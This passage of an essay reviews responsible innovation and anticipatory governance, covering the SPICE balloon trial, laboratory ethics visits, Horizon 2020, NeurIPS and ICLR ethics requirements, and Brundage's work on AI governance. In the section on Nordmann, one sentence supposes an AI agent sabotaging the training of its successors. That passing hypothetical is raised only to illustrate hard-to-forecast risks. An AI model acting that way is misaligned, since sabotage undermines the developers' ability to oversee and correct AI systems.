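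The paper gives no formula for settling these conflicts and leaves institutions to negotiate them case by case. That is reasonable, but it also lets an institution do only the easy parts and say that it struck a balance.

### The parts of anticipatory governance

Two of the three activities in anticipatory governance overlap with responsible innovation. Foresight is nearly the same as anticipation, and engagement is nearly the same as inclusion. Stilgoe and Guston acknowledge that responsible innovation builds on this American approach.

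Integration, the remaining activity, overlaps with reflexivity, and midstream modulation belongs to both. Guston made the case for integration in a set of slides, *Anticipatory Governance* (2011): "Scientists know things we don't, and vice versa". Integration includes teaching as well as research. In one project, a team from Guston's centre joined a laboratory group's normal meetings five times over a semester to discuss ethics. The members mostly wanted to talk about how they treated their research animals, many of them primates, which they could raise without a scenario.

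Guston uses the word "ensemble-ization" for running the three activities together. Two researchers from the centre tried this with the city of Phoenix, which had to write a long-term plan under state law. Through a graduate course, they developed scenarios of how the city might grow, gathered residents' views neighbourhood by neighbourhood, and brought possible uses of nanotechnology into the planning discussions. The course gave the city help it needed and let the students work for a real client.

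Phoenix had a planning department that could use the results, but most of the centre's other work had no similar body to use it. The two frameworks differ mainly in how they deal with this gap. Guston's definition of anticipatory governance includes managing technologies, but none of his three activities is about changing a decision. He described the centre's job as researching and demonstrating the necessary capacities, not putting them fully into practice. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten made responsiveness a separate dimension, partly to connect such experimental work, which often relied on academic volunteers, to the institutions that fund and direct research.

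Guston considered what would get institutions to change. His model was the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which let American universities profit from patents on publicly funded research. Some academics had disliked commerce, but the prospect of income won many universities over. Anticipatory governance would need a similarly strong incentive and a political coalition to pass it, and in 2010 he could name neither.

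### Four versions of anticipatory governance

Other people use "anticipatory governance" for quite different activities. Muiderman's doctoral thesis, *The Anticipatory Governance of Sustainable Futures* (2022), sorted the academic literature into four approaches by how people think about the future, what they do about it now and what they want to achieve. The scanner questions are illustrations.

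| Futures | What people do now | Aim | A question about the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Plan strategically | Reduce risks | How many false alarms will it cause, and at what cost? |
| Plausible | Build preparedness | Cope with uncertainty | What should clinics have ready if it finds untreatable diseases? |
| Pluralistic | Mobilise people | Create alternatives together | What kind of health care do people want, and does it need a scanner? |
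| Performative | Examine claims about the future | Expose their political effects | Who gains when people call early diagnosis the future of medicine? |

A claim about the future is "performative" if it has effects now, whether or not it comes true. If enough investors believe that early diagnosis is the future of medicine, they will put more money into scanners and less into other things.

A planner who works with probable futures is doing risk management over a longer period, perhaps decades. This can be very useful, but it doesn't let people challenge the purpose of a technology. They can do that only when they work with pluralistic or performative futures. Guston's version of anticipatory governance seems to fall mostly between plausible and pluralistic.

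Muiderman then looked at practice, mainly in climate and food projects in West Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Central America. Most practitioners mixed several approaches, and many invited participants to imagine quite different futures. The resulting policies were still rather technocratic and geared to prediction and reducing risk. Officials often fitted participants' visions into existing policy frameworks without questioning them. This evidence comes from public bodies dealing with sustainability, so it might not carry over to companies developing new technologies, although companies have at least as much reason to protect plans they have already made.

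Similar evidence comes from technology itself. *Enacting anticipatory heuristics* (2023) analyses 17 published exercises in responsible innovation, anticipatory governance and related approaches. Most explored a technology's possible impacts, and only five explicitly questioned its social and political purposes, even though the people behind the exercises had chosen these frameworks because they wanted to look beyond risk. Some of those five still took the technology for granted and discussed how to promote it with fewer problems. The sample is small and the analysis exploratory.

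### Does anticipation require knowledge of the future?

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thinks the problem starts with the idea of anticipating the future. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he agrees that it is good to be prepared but denies that this requires even tentative knowledge of what the future will be like. Firefighters train for a plane crashing into a nuclear power plant, and learner drivers are taught that a child may run after a ball. They are preparing for accidents that can happen in the world as it is, and they know about them because versions of them have happened before.

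Nordmann calls this kind of future trivial, since it is just the next moment in a familiar world. A non-trivial future is a world that new technology has transformed. He thinks people who try to anticipate one run into several problems.

Nordmann argues that attempts to anticipate a future world are paternalistic, because its inhabitants will have built the technology into their lives and will judge it by values we can't foresee. Such attempts also encourage the illusion that experts can steer history by stepping in at the right moment. He objects to treating Collingridge's dilemma as a problem that technology assessors could solve. He also argues that these attempts overlook what already exists, such as fracking, an old idea that surprised policymakers because they expected the energy supply of the future to come from the latest science.

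Nordmann would keep the scenarios but treat them as proposals. A writer could describe a society where everyone takes a weekly scan, much as a traveller describes a foreign country, and readers could decide whether they would like to live there without needing to know whether it was coming. He argues that once an organiser labels the scenario a "possible future", people can only expect it, prepare for it or try to prevent it. He is an awkward opponent for responsible innovation because he also wants the public to judge purposes, but thinks forecasts get in the way.

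His argument is weakest for dangers with little precedent. Firefighters can train for a plane crash because planes have crashed before. A lab that wonders whether an AI agent could sabotage the training of its successors has a much shorter record to learn from. Before spending a lot of money on prevention, the lab needs some view of whether this could really happen, which is harder to judge than whether it would be bad.

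Stilgoe and Guston quote one answer to the charge of paternalism from the futures scholar Cynthia Selin, who thought that later generations were more likely to condemn us for negligence. People who build a technology without thinking about its future users also make a choice on their behalf, with less care.

The most common reply to Nordmann is that anticipation isn't prediction. People can learn from a set of scenarios even if none of them comes true, whereas a forecaster is wrong if the forecast fails. Urueña (2022) develops this reply in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*. He accepts many of Nordmann's warnings but argues that they apply to a narrow idea of anticipation as preparedness based on knowledge of the future.

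Urueña distinguishes four modes of anticipation. In the predictivist mode, people forecast. In the strategic mode, they work out which steps would lead to a future or avoid it. In the exploratory mode, they use imagined worlds to learn about their present choices. In the critical-hermeneutic mode, they analyze the futures that others are already promoting, and ask who made them and whom they leave out. Urueña thinks Nordmann's arguments strengthen the case for this last mode. He also points out that the thought experiments Nordmann likes could count as anticipation.

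If they do, part of the dispute is about terminology. Anyone who gives this reply also concedes that nobody has defined anticipation very well, a complaint advocates have made themselves. Urueña calls it under-theorised in both frameworks. *Enacting anticipatory heuristics* quotes Guston as calling it perhaps the most crucial dimension but saying that people had "even poorer intuitions" about it than about the others. Distinguishing four modes is an improvement, but an organisation can still pick the most comfortable one and call it anticipation.

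The distinction between anticipation and prediction answers the claim that these frameworks need a forecast to work. It doesn't fully answer Nordmann, who had in mind knowledge that falls short of prediction. Whoever chooses the scenarios has to decide which ones are plausible, and that is still a judgement about the future. The distinction also doesn't stop anticipation from sliding back into prediction, which is roughly what Muiderman found. Aykut and colleagues add, in an editorial for *Science & Technology Studies*, that experts who produce information about the future make the future less open and may close off political options.

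Organisers' claim to be anticipating rather than predicting would be more convincing if at least one of their scenarios left the technology out and participants could reject the whole set. If every scenario starts with a scanner in every clinic, the organisers have already predicted that scanners will be widely adopted, even if they offer five versions of what happens next.

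## Have they changed the course of research outside AI?

Advocates of responsible innovation and anticipatory governance have plenty of evidence that researchers who take part in exercises such as scenario workshops think more about the social side of their work. They have some evidence that these researchers change their habits in the laboratory, but very little that a technology has gone in a new direction. Much of this evidence also comes from people who designed or ran the exercises, and they had reasons to notice successes.

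### The balloon that never flew

In the clearest case, researchers called off an experiment. SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a British project on geoengineering, the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the climate. It studied whether people could spray particles such as sulphur into the stratosphere to reflect a few per cent of incoming sunlight and so reduce global warming. According to Physics World, the team planned to test the delivery system by pumping water to a height of one kilometre through a hose hung from a helium balloon. The water would not have affected the climate. The engineers wanted to see how the balloon and hose behaved, in case somebody later wanted a much taller version.

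The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the project's main funder, put a stage-gate in front of the trial. The team could carry on with its desk and laboratory work, but it couldn't launch the balloon until a panel had judged it against five criteria. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten list them in the 2013 article that set out their framework. In simpler wording, the team had to show that it had:

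1. identified the risks of the trial and kept them to an acceptable level
2. complied with the relevant regulations
3. planned how to explain the project and its purpose clearly
4. described how people might use the technology and with what effects, and arranged to review this later
5. found ways to learn what the public and other interested groups thought

The panel met in June 2011. It accepted the team's case on safety and regulation, but asked for more work on the explanation, the possible uses and the public's views.

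The framework clearly made a difference here. A safety officer would have asked about risks and regulations anyway, but all the gaps were in the parts that responsible innovation had added, so the balloon would probably have flown under ordinary risk management.

The council postponed the trial, and more than 50 non-governmental organisations signed a letter calling on the authorities to cancel it. They had little objection to the water itself but were worried about what the hose was for.

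A patent application for the balloon technology then came to light. The Conversation, a website where academics write about the news, reported that the application was filed before the SPICE team proposed its project and named two of the team's members. The funders had known about this before they awarded the £1.6 million grant, but some members of the team learned the details much later and worried that someone might use the patent to make money. The Conversation found no suggestion that the patent holders had acted improperly, and said they had wanted to protect their intellectual property rather than profit from it. In May 2012 the team itself cancelled the trial.

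The people involved gave different reasons for the decision. Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, who led the project, cited the possible conflict of interest over the patent and the lack of any international agreement on how to govern such research, according to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*. Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer named on the patent application, put more of the blame on the funder. He told Physics World that the council had taken a very long time to open the gate and that "we've decided we've had enough of waiting". One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the team's failure to clear the gate was enough reason on its own to postpone the trial.

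These accounts fit together fairly well. The panel never rejected the trial, but its request for more work delayed it, and during the delay the patent became a problem and opponents organised. Without the gate, the team could probably have flown the balloon before most of this happened. The gate therefore probably changed the outcome, mainly through the delay.

It is harder to say whether the outcome was good. The engineers lost a physically harmless experiment and some data on an idea that governments may one day take seriously. Someone who expects policymakers to need that data could reasonably think this loss outweighed the benefits of the process, but people who think early engineering work builds momentum towards using a technology would say that a harmless trial was the right moment to stop and talk.

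The gate also came late. The project had started in a "sandpit", a workshop where researchers devise new projects for a funder, and the same sandpit supported a second geoengineering project. By the time the panel met, the council had decided to pay for research on spraying particles into the stratosphere, and the panel had no power to ask whether the project should exist. The third criterion required the team to explain its purpose but not to defend it. None of the five criteria required the team to say who stood to gain, so it could have met all of them without mentioning the patent.

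Members of the public seem to have cared about the larger question. In a public engagement study on the trial, almost all participants were willing to let it go ahead, but very few were comfortable with the idea of using the particles. The research councils fed these findings into the process. But the panel could rule only on the trial, so it could do little about people's doubts over the technology.

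Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten present SPICE as a case study of their framework. Two of the three had helped to run the process they were assessing. They knew it far better than an outsider could have, though one might have given more weight to Hunt's complaint about the waiting.

### Twenty laboratories with a visitor

Nobody can rerun SPICE without the gate to see what would have happened. Researchers have more cases to compare for midstream modulation, in which a visiting social scientist or philosopher talks to scientists about their decisions as they make them. Fisher and Guston (2012), in *STIR*, reported on the 20 studies by doctoral students in the Socio-Technical Integration Research project, which covered ten countries. Each student visited two laboratories that worked in similar fields but in different places. One student, for example, went to physics laboratories in the United States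 and China. These pairs could show whether the method worked in more than one setting, but not what the same scientists would have done without a visitor.

At the start of the visits, scientists often denied that their work involved decisions or politics. "We don't really make decisions around here," one laboratory director told Shannon Conley, a political scientist. Later, a participant in the same study worked through her questions about something he was doing and said, "I guess this really is a decision!" Fisher and Guston describe this shift as typical. In another laboratory, a scientist who had said there were no politics in his work looked again at his own technical diagram and started pointing out the politics in it.

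Some of the scientists also began to do things differently:

- In a laboratory where hardly anyone wore a lab coat, several people put theirs back on after a visitor raised safety at a group meeting.
- An environmental engineer first dismissed the conversations as "a waste of time". Soon afterwards he stopped throwing nanomaterials into the municipal rubbish and called a meeting to decide whether they were hazardous waste. The group couldn't settle it.
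- A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients.
- A researcher was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates, and had found none sticking in tests of the wet cycle. He switched to the dry cycle, which was much more revealing. The change had come up earlier in a session with the visitor.

The detergent study is the best example of a visitor affecting the science itself, although a researcher who has found nothing with one approach already has good reason to try another. The lab coats and the rubbish are ordinary health and safety matters that a competent risk assessor would also have raised.

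None of these changes altered a laboratory's purpose. The philosopher Federica Lucivero came closer to doing so when she told an American research group that it was justifying its work with two contradictory visions of where the work would lead. The director acknowledged a possible tension and suggested that it might soon be time to reconsider the research agenda.

Fisher and Guston were reporting to the National Science Foundation, which had funded the project, on a method Fisher had developed. They presumably picked some of their better stories. Even so, they say only that new considerations and new options "occasionally" combined to change a decision. A year and a half after a visit, one laboratory director said that some changes had "stuck" and others hadn't. The director thought changes lasted only if they were related to what the student already wanted from the research. If so, a visitor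 may be good at helping scientists pursue the aims they already have, but much less good at getting them to adopt new ones.

The lab coat example comes from Schuurbiers (2011), *What happens in the Lab*, a study that did have a comparison group. Schuurbiers worked with eight doctoral students in molecular biology, four at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and four at Arizona State. He followed two in each place for 12 weeks, spending 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory. The other four gave interviews at the beginning and end but had no regular conversations with him.

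Schuurbiers distinguished two kinds of learning. In first-order learning, people get better at solving problems while taking their own values for granted. One student found a calculation error while going back over his work to explain it. Another saw a diagram of his project and realised that he was pursuing too many lines of research at once. In second-order learning, people examine their values and assumptions.

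For example, one student had to choose between putting a human gene and a mouse gene into a micro-organism. He and his supervisors had discussed only technical questions, such as which gene would work better. Schuurbiers asked why the gene's source should matter, and the student said that using the human one would put "a piece of human in a micro-organism". He had already chosen the mouse gene, so the conversation revealed a moral reason behind his decision without changing it.

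Schuurbiers also asked the students what their research was for. They generally replied that nobody can predict which research will benefit society, so funders shouldn't insist on relevance. He then asked how a funder with limited money should choose between projects. The students came to see that the funder needed some criterion, and that any criterion would involve judging what knowledge is worth to other people. They found this question of purpose interesting, but they couldn't act on the answer because they were doctoral students on projects funded mostly with private money.

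Schuurbiers wrote that the value of these discussions lay "not so much in having motivated directly observable changes in practice" as in the critical reflection itself. Each group had only four students, and the visitor himself judged what they had learned, so the study can show that this kind of reflection is possible in a working laboratory, but not how often it would happen or whether it lasts. He recommended combining the visits with work at the institutional and policy levels, where people have more power over what gets funded.

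Most of the visits were to academic laboratories. As of 2012, researchers had rarely tried to find out whether the method suited companies, whose managers may be less patient with a visitor who asks why they are making the product.

### Eighty-six citizens and a questionnaire

The National Citizens' Technology Forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement was a month-long exercise for people outside the laboratory. According to the organisers' brochure, quoted in Foresight Institute's *US citizens weigh in on nanotechnology for human enhancement*, 86 people took part on six panels, ranging from teenagers to pensioners, none with expertise in nanotechnology. They studied background material, met face to face and questioned scientists in nine two-hour online sessions. Each panel then wrote a report on its hopes, concerns and recommendations.

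The organisers gave participants the same questionnaire before and after. The share who were at least somewhat certain that the technologies' benefits outweighed their risks fell from 82% to 66%, according to NC State University's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns*. If all 86 people answered both times, that is a net drop of about 14 people. Most still favoured the technologies, but they became more cautious as they learned more, which is the opposite of what the deficit model predicts.

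Participants also came away with more trust and more confidence that they could understand such issues and take part in politics. A before-and-after questionnaire is a reasonable way to detect these benefits, but it is less good at identifying why participants changed. They might have become more cautious because of the discussion, the reading material or the particular experts they met. They were also better educated, richer and more liberal than Americans overall, so it is hard to say what a typical group would have concluded.

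As with the laboratory visits, the people who ran the forum also evaluated it. Patrick Hamlett and Michael Cobb of North Carolina State University did the work under a subcontract from Guston's centre, and wrote the official report, *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (2008), with Guston.

The effect on policy is much harder to find. The organisers had told people during recruitment that the forum was meant to produce recommendations for policymakers, but it had no direct link to them. *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a book chapter about the experiment, says it is questionable whether the recommendations could affect policy, but leaves open the possibility of indirect influence, which is difficult to rule out. The organisers could measure a change in 86 people by asking them the same questions twice, but they had no similar way to trace an idea from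 a panel in one city to a decision in Washington.

Guston has claimed wider results for his centre. In his 2011 slides, he credited one foresight exercise with a changed research agenda and strategy, and one public engagement project with a changed strategic focus and "different communication on museum floor". He gave no comparison or measurement in the slides, so these claims are best treated as leads to follow up. The change in museum communication is a good result, but a modest one for a framework meant to help society manage its technologies.

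### An €80 billion research programme

Advocates could reasonably reply that small experiments have small effects, and that the frameworks need a large funder's backing. Horizon 2020, the EU research programme, had a budget of nearly €80 billion and officially made responsible research and innovation (RRI) a priority across all its activities.

Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues (2020), in *Improve Alignment Of Research Policy And Societal Values*, examined what became of that priority. They counted €1.88 billion spent on more than 1,100 projects related to some dimension of RRI, a little over 2% of the programme. This count is broader than the €462 million set aside for the science-and-society strand. They looked for RRI by reading official documents for 19 parts of the programme, interviewing 257 people from seven groups with a stake in it, and using software to search the stated objectives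 of all 13,644 projects available at the time. The software searched for 10 to 12 keywords for each of the Commission's six "keys", such as ethics and public engagement.

Novitzky and colleagues found that RRI was prominent in high-level policy documents, less so in calls for grant applications, and largely absent from the criteria reviewers used to score them. They also found that many people who used the term didn't understand it properly. They cite a survey of more than 3,100 researchers with Horizon 2020 funding, the vast majority of whom were unfamiliar with the concept.

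The missing criteria probably explain a lot. A scientist applying for a grant has limited space and wants to win, so they have little reason to spend a page on public engagement if reviewers won't give marks for it. The SPICE team, by contrast, couldn't launch its balloon until it had answered the panel's questions.

The study is broader than the laboratory visits and the citizens' forum, but it provides less detail about what happened inside any project. A team could work closely with patients without using any of the keywords in its objectives, or use several of them and then do nothing. Novitzky and colleagues point out that researchers who have never heard of RRI aren't necessarily irresponsible. They also acknowledge that they studied the programme at one point in time, while it was still running, which makes it hard to establish causes. They call the progress "nontrivial" when set against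 the history of science. NewHoRRIzon's *Lacking integration of societal needs and ethical concerns* (2019), an earlier policy brief from the same EU-funded research project, had similarly described society's needs and values as only "modestly integrated" into Horizon 2020.

A project could also score well on keys such as open access and gender equality without anyone asking why it was worth doing. So the low scores are disappointing even by this easy standard, and high scores wouldn't have shown that RRI had changed the direction of European research.

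In the founders' own review, published the following year, Owen and colleagues write that social scientists were often attached to a technical project as a parallel or loosely connected team. In computing, the Commission paid for "sister projects" that accompanied the mainstream research and drew lessons from it. The engineers could therefore leave responsibility to someone else. Owen and colleagues conclude that such projects have not created "a self-sustaining culture of RRI". They add that RRI had largely failed to change how universities reward their staff, and that some grant holders who disliked the keys tactically ignored them.

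Owen and colleagues also suggest that one of RRI's most enduring legacies may be the community that grew up around it over ten years. That community included scientists, engineers and people outside universities as well as scholars of science and technology, and its members learned a good deal about how to run joint projects with the public. The review is a recollection by three people who were closely involved, and it does not measure RRI's effects. But they had set out to transform how innovation works and had every reason to claim more, so it is telling that they named a community rather than a technology that had turned out differently because of RRI.

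Neither group thinks this counts against the idea itself. Owen and colleagues want to recover the original vision, which they think the Commission never really tried. Novitzky and colleagues blame how officials put RRI into practice, and warn that when a policy like this fails, people often question the principle instead of the implementation.

This defence is fair up to a point, since it is hard to judge a framework from programmes that never applied it. But the Commission had money, senior support and several years, and it still settled for the keys. Novitzky and colleagues mention the pressures that worked against RRI, including the competing goals of scientific excellence and economic value. Most research funders face those pressures, so a framework that works only without them isn't much use.

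Novitzky and colleagues recommend writing RRI consistently into calls for proposals and the criteria for choosing projects. Horizon Europe has partly done this for open science, since reviewers now count a team's open-science plans towards the excellence of its proposal. But reviewers can check a data-sharing plan fairly easily, and would find it much harder to mark a team's reasons for doing the research out of five.

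## What happened when universities, funders and governments tried them on AI?

Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Innovation* (2016) that early work on the social effects of AI mostly examined one application at a time, which gave little guidance to researchers working on anything else. He suggested borrowing from responsible innovation, an approach until then used mainly in fields such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and geoengineering. Under his proposal, AI researchers would consider the social consequences of their design choices, reflect on which applications they worked on, and ask the public what it wanted from AI and what it needed to know.

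At least two of these are questions about purpose, so the framework's main aim carried over to AI. Brundage suggested that such frameworks might reduce the risk of global catastrophe from AI and other new technologies, but might not be enough over a longer period, according to notes of his conversation with the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy (*Miles Brundage on responsible innovation*, 2014).

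### Brundage's verdict on AI governance

In his dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which Guston supervised, Brundage assessed AI governance as a whole on the four dimensions of Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten and found it weak on all of them.

On anticipation, he found many forecasts and scenarios, but forecasters tended to start from scratch, which made their work hard to compare. He contrasted this with energy, where a US government agency collects data and an international climate panel gathers expert opinion. Energy analysts still disagree, but they can usually say what they disagree about. AI experts had also missed some large developments. In a 2005 collection on the next 25 years of AI, the contributors mentioned neural networks only in passing, though these later came to dominate the field.

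Reflexivity was "too low". A survey had found that AI researchers disagreed widely about when AI would reach certain milestones, yet tended to think their colleagues agreed with them.

People in AI often took inclusion to mean recruiting more women and members of ethnic minorities into the profession. Brundage thought this was worthwhile but too narrow, because it gave the people affected by AI no say in its design. The White House's public workshops on AI in 2016 were mostly lectures followed by questions. Brundage preferred NASA's forums on asteroids, where members of the public studied prepared material and then discussed options the agency was choosing between.

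He called responsiveness "highly limited". Some ethical principles for AI were too abstract to affect anyone's daily work, and people ignored some of the specific ones. For example, a group convened by a British research council said that robots should not deceive vulnerable users about being machines. A company later promoted a talking robot called Sophia as if it had interests of its own, and Saudi Arabia gave it honorary citizenship.

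This was one scholar's reading of the literature, from before ChatGPT, and he judged AI against a framework his supervisor had helped inspire. Even so, most of his examples are fair criticisms of how the field worked then.

### Why publication became the central problem

Brundage also thought the framework needed an addition for general-purpose technologies. The same AI model may write poems, computer programs and propaganda, and copies of it cost almost nothing. When OpenAI released the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in November 2019, a free website was running it within an hour. Developers therefore lose much of their control over a model when they publish it, and Brundage argued they need shared norms about what to release and when.

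Developers also need to cooperate, because one developer achieves little by holding a model back if another publishes an equivalent one the following week. His main example was OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, which he took part in as an employee.

This addition was useful because writers on responsible innovation had paid little attention to publication, but it moved the discussion towards risk. Brundage had earlier turned his three concerns into questions for researchers, including which fields they should apply AI to and what the public wanted from it. In the dissertation he added a fourth question, about how developers could prevent harmful uses and cooperate to publish responsibly. A risk manager would ask the same question, and a lab could answer it very well by delaying the release of a text generator for six months, without considering whether anyone needed it.

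Brundage recommended that governments look systematically for socially useful applications of AI, especially unprofitable ones that companies would neglect. He noted that nobody had compared uses of AI by the good they do, as GiveWell does for charities. He also wanted far more people to take part in decisions, and warned that a small group with better foresight might use it to "entrench power".

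### What his exercises produced

He tried three methods, mostly with experts. The first was expert elicitation, which draws out what specialists know but haven't written down. In February 2017, he and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk brought together about three dozen people from fields such as cybersecurity and counterterrorism to discuss malicious uses of AI. The resulting report came out a year later, and its website had more than 70,000 visits.

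The participants foresaw that people would use AI to make fake media, but they didn't consider that someone might put a former partner's face in fake pornography, which soon happened. Brundage also noticed that AI researchers who read drafts were happy to speculate about misuse but much warier of changing their habit of publishing openly.

In June 2017 he held a scenario workshop in Oxford with 11 participants. They sorted possible futures into four combinations, by whether countries and companies competed or cooperated over AI and whether governments treated it as a security matter. One group imagined an international laboratory for AI, modelled on the physics centre CERN, and another imagined export controls and strong surveillance. The participants spent so long choosing the two dimensions that they had little time to write the scenarios.

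Brundage had predicted that the workshop would make people less sure of their forecasts. Their average confidence barely changed, from 58.75 to 58.59 out of 100, but with so few people he could easily have missed a real effect. Some participants said they now considered a wider range of futures.

Of the nine people who answered both rounds of the survey, eight described the AI research community as mostly open about its work. But four of the nine wanted it to be mostly closed in future, while two wanted it completely open. Responsible innovation is supposed to bring out this kind of disagreement about what people want. However, this one was among a few experts and concerned how to share AI rather than what to build.

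Brundage's third method was formal modelling. He and a collaborator began a computer simulation of AI developers who share their research, but immediately had trouble working out how sharing would change each developer's capabilities. If two developers with capabilities of 10 and 20 tell each other everything, they probably don't both end up with 30, because their knowledge overlaps and neither can copy the other's staff or hardware. Many of the results were implausible, and they never finished the model. Brundage concluded that people arguing about openness in AI had left many of their assumptions unstated.

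He had more success with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. People often describe competition over AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cutting corners on safety whatever the other does. Brundage suggested that it might be a stag hunt, in which cooperation pays best if both sides do it. These invented numbers show how much one lab gains in each case:

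| | The other lab cooperates | The other lab cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| This lab cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| This lab cuts corners | 3 | 2 |

If this lab is sure that the other will cooperate, it should cooperate too, because 4 is better than 3. If it is sure that the other will cut corners, it should do the same, because 2 is better than 0. In between, suppose it puts the chance of cooperation at *p*. Cooperating is then worth 4*p* on average, and cutting corners is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is *p* + 2. Cooperating is better when *p* is more than two-thirds. (Swapping the 4 and the 3 would give a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would help.)

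In later work with Amanda Askell and Gillian Hadfield, Brundage listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is high trust, which here means a high *p*. The other four change the numbers in the table so that less trust is needed: a bigger shared benefit from cooperating, a smaller loss for a lab that cooperates alone, a smaller gain from taking advantage of the other lab, and a worse result if both cut corners. This helps in thinking about how to avoid a race, but the table assumes that both labs have already decided to build the technology, and it doesn't include the public as a player.

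### Making AI researchers write about consequences

Brundage's workshops involved a few dozen people. NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences, tried something much larger in 2020 when it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, "both positive and negative".

For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted NeurIPS papers. The average length was 169 words. About 10% of the papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". NeurIPS had allowed this for very theoretical work, and a quarter of the theory papers opted out, compared with 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

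The statements leaned positive. On average, they contained 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative", and words for strengths were about twice as common as words for limitations. Counting words is crude, since an author can write "negative" while denying any negative effects. But authors had a reason to play down harms, because they were writing for the reviewers who would decide whether to accept their papers.

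Some authors took the task seriously. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 statements and found discussions of privacy, jobs and the environment, among other things, with suggestions for reducing harm. They also noted that the people writing the statements had received little official guidance.

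The conference could act on ethical problems but rarely did. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that organisers sent 13 papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. They rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data. Organisers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

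The organisers dropped the separate statement after one year. They said authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and more flexibility in how they wrote about it. In 2021 they introduced a checklist that covered topics such as reproducibility and asked whether authors had discussed "any potential negative societal impacts". Ashurst and colleagues thought that one year with light guidance was too short to judge what the original requirement could have achieved.

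The change also narrowed the question. Authors who must describe positive consequences have to say what their work might be good for, even if the answer is self-serving, but the 2021 question asked only about harm. Neither version invited anyone outside the field to respond, and only three of the 1,898 papers had an author based at an institution in Africa.

Toby Shevlane, a legal scholar, interviewed 42 members of the AI research community for his Oxford thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. The thesis covers these conference rules and the release of GPT-2 and GPT-3. He found minor successes but slow progress, and argued that scientific institutions are an insecure base for this kind of governance. Conferences exist to judge whether research is good science. Shevlane worried that if nothing changed, people would build and share extremely powerful AI without deciding together "what AI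 should be developed and what should go undeveloped".

### What researchers do once the reviewers have gone

Writing about harm is useful if it leads people to do something differently. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does at ICLR, another leading AI conference, which publishes its reviews and rejected papers. ICLR reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethical concerns. The researchers found 2,498 flagged submissions, 1,857 of which were withdrawn or rejected. They then searched for later versions of those papers and confirmed 446.

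In 217 of the 446, they could see no change related to the concern. In another 153, the authors had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of limitations. Only 76 (17%) had changed their methods or procedures, for instance by removing people's identities from data, obtaining consent or adding a safety test.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. Usually only one reviewer had raised the ethical concern, so the next panel might never hear of it. One researcher said that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared the process to a coin flip. Only three of the 25 researchers they approached agreed to talk, so we can't tell from these remarks how common such views are.

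The 17% figure may understate the effect of the flags. The study leaves out papers that ICLR accepted, which authors may have changed to get in, and projects that researchers abandoned because of the criticism. The figure may also overstate the effect, since some authors would have improved their methods anyway. Still, the pattern fits Horizon 2020, where researchers responded to whatever reviewers scored.

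The other problem is that by the time a reviewer sees a paper, its authors have chosen the research question, collected the data and run most of the experiments. Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics review before the full paper, and a rule that authors disclose past ethics flags when they resubmit.

### Stanford's condition on grants

Stanford University had already tried reviewing AI projects before funding them. Under its Ethics and Society Review, which *ESR* (2021) describes, researchers applying to one of the university's AI grant programmes submit a short statement of the harms their project might cause to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of academics from across the university reads the statement and may ask for changes. The researchers can't receive the grant until they have completed the process.

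This resembles the stage-gate that delayed the SPICE balloon, but it comes before the project starts, when plans are easy to change. An ordinary university ethics board mostly protects a study's participants, while the Stanford panel considers everyone else the study might affect.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It most often raised harms to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers surveyed, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

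The 58% is a much better result than an optional paragraph at the end of a paper would suggest. But researchers reported it to the people who ran the review, and "influenced" could mean a new research plan or one extra meeting. The figure also isn't comparable with the 17% at ICLR, because Nishi and colleagues looked for changes in the papers themselves.

The review did little to open the purposes of the research to question. The grant programme had already chosen the proposals on their merits, and the panel then considered what might go wrong with them. A researcher might well have rethought a project's aim after talking to a philosopher or a doctor. But the panel had no mandate to ask whether the university should spend the money on different research, and its members were academics, not members of the public.

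### The Human Brain Project and the British programmes

The European Union built responsible innovation into a much larger project, the Human Brain Project. It ran from 2013 to 2023 and aimed to simulate the brain on supercomputers and develop brain-inspired computing. Its ethics and society division included a foresight laboratory and consulted the public. In 2018 the division published an opinion on military, intelligence and other security uses of brain research.

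However, the most serious argument about the project's purpose started outside its ethics division. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission that called the project too narrow and badly run, and threatened to boycott it. After mediation, the project reformed its leadership and restored some of the cognitive neuroscience it had cut from its core. The critics had scientific standing and a credible threat, while the ethics division worked inside the project and mostly within its aims. Much of what others know about the division's influence comes from people who belonged to it.

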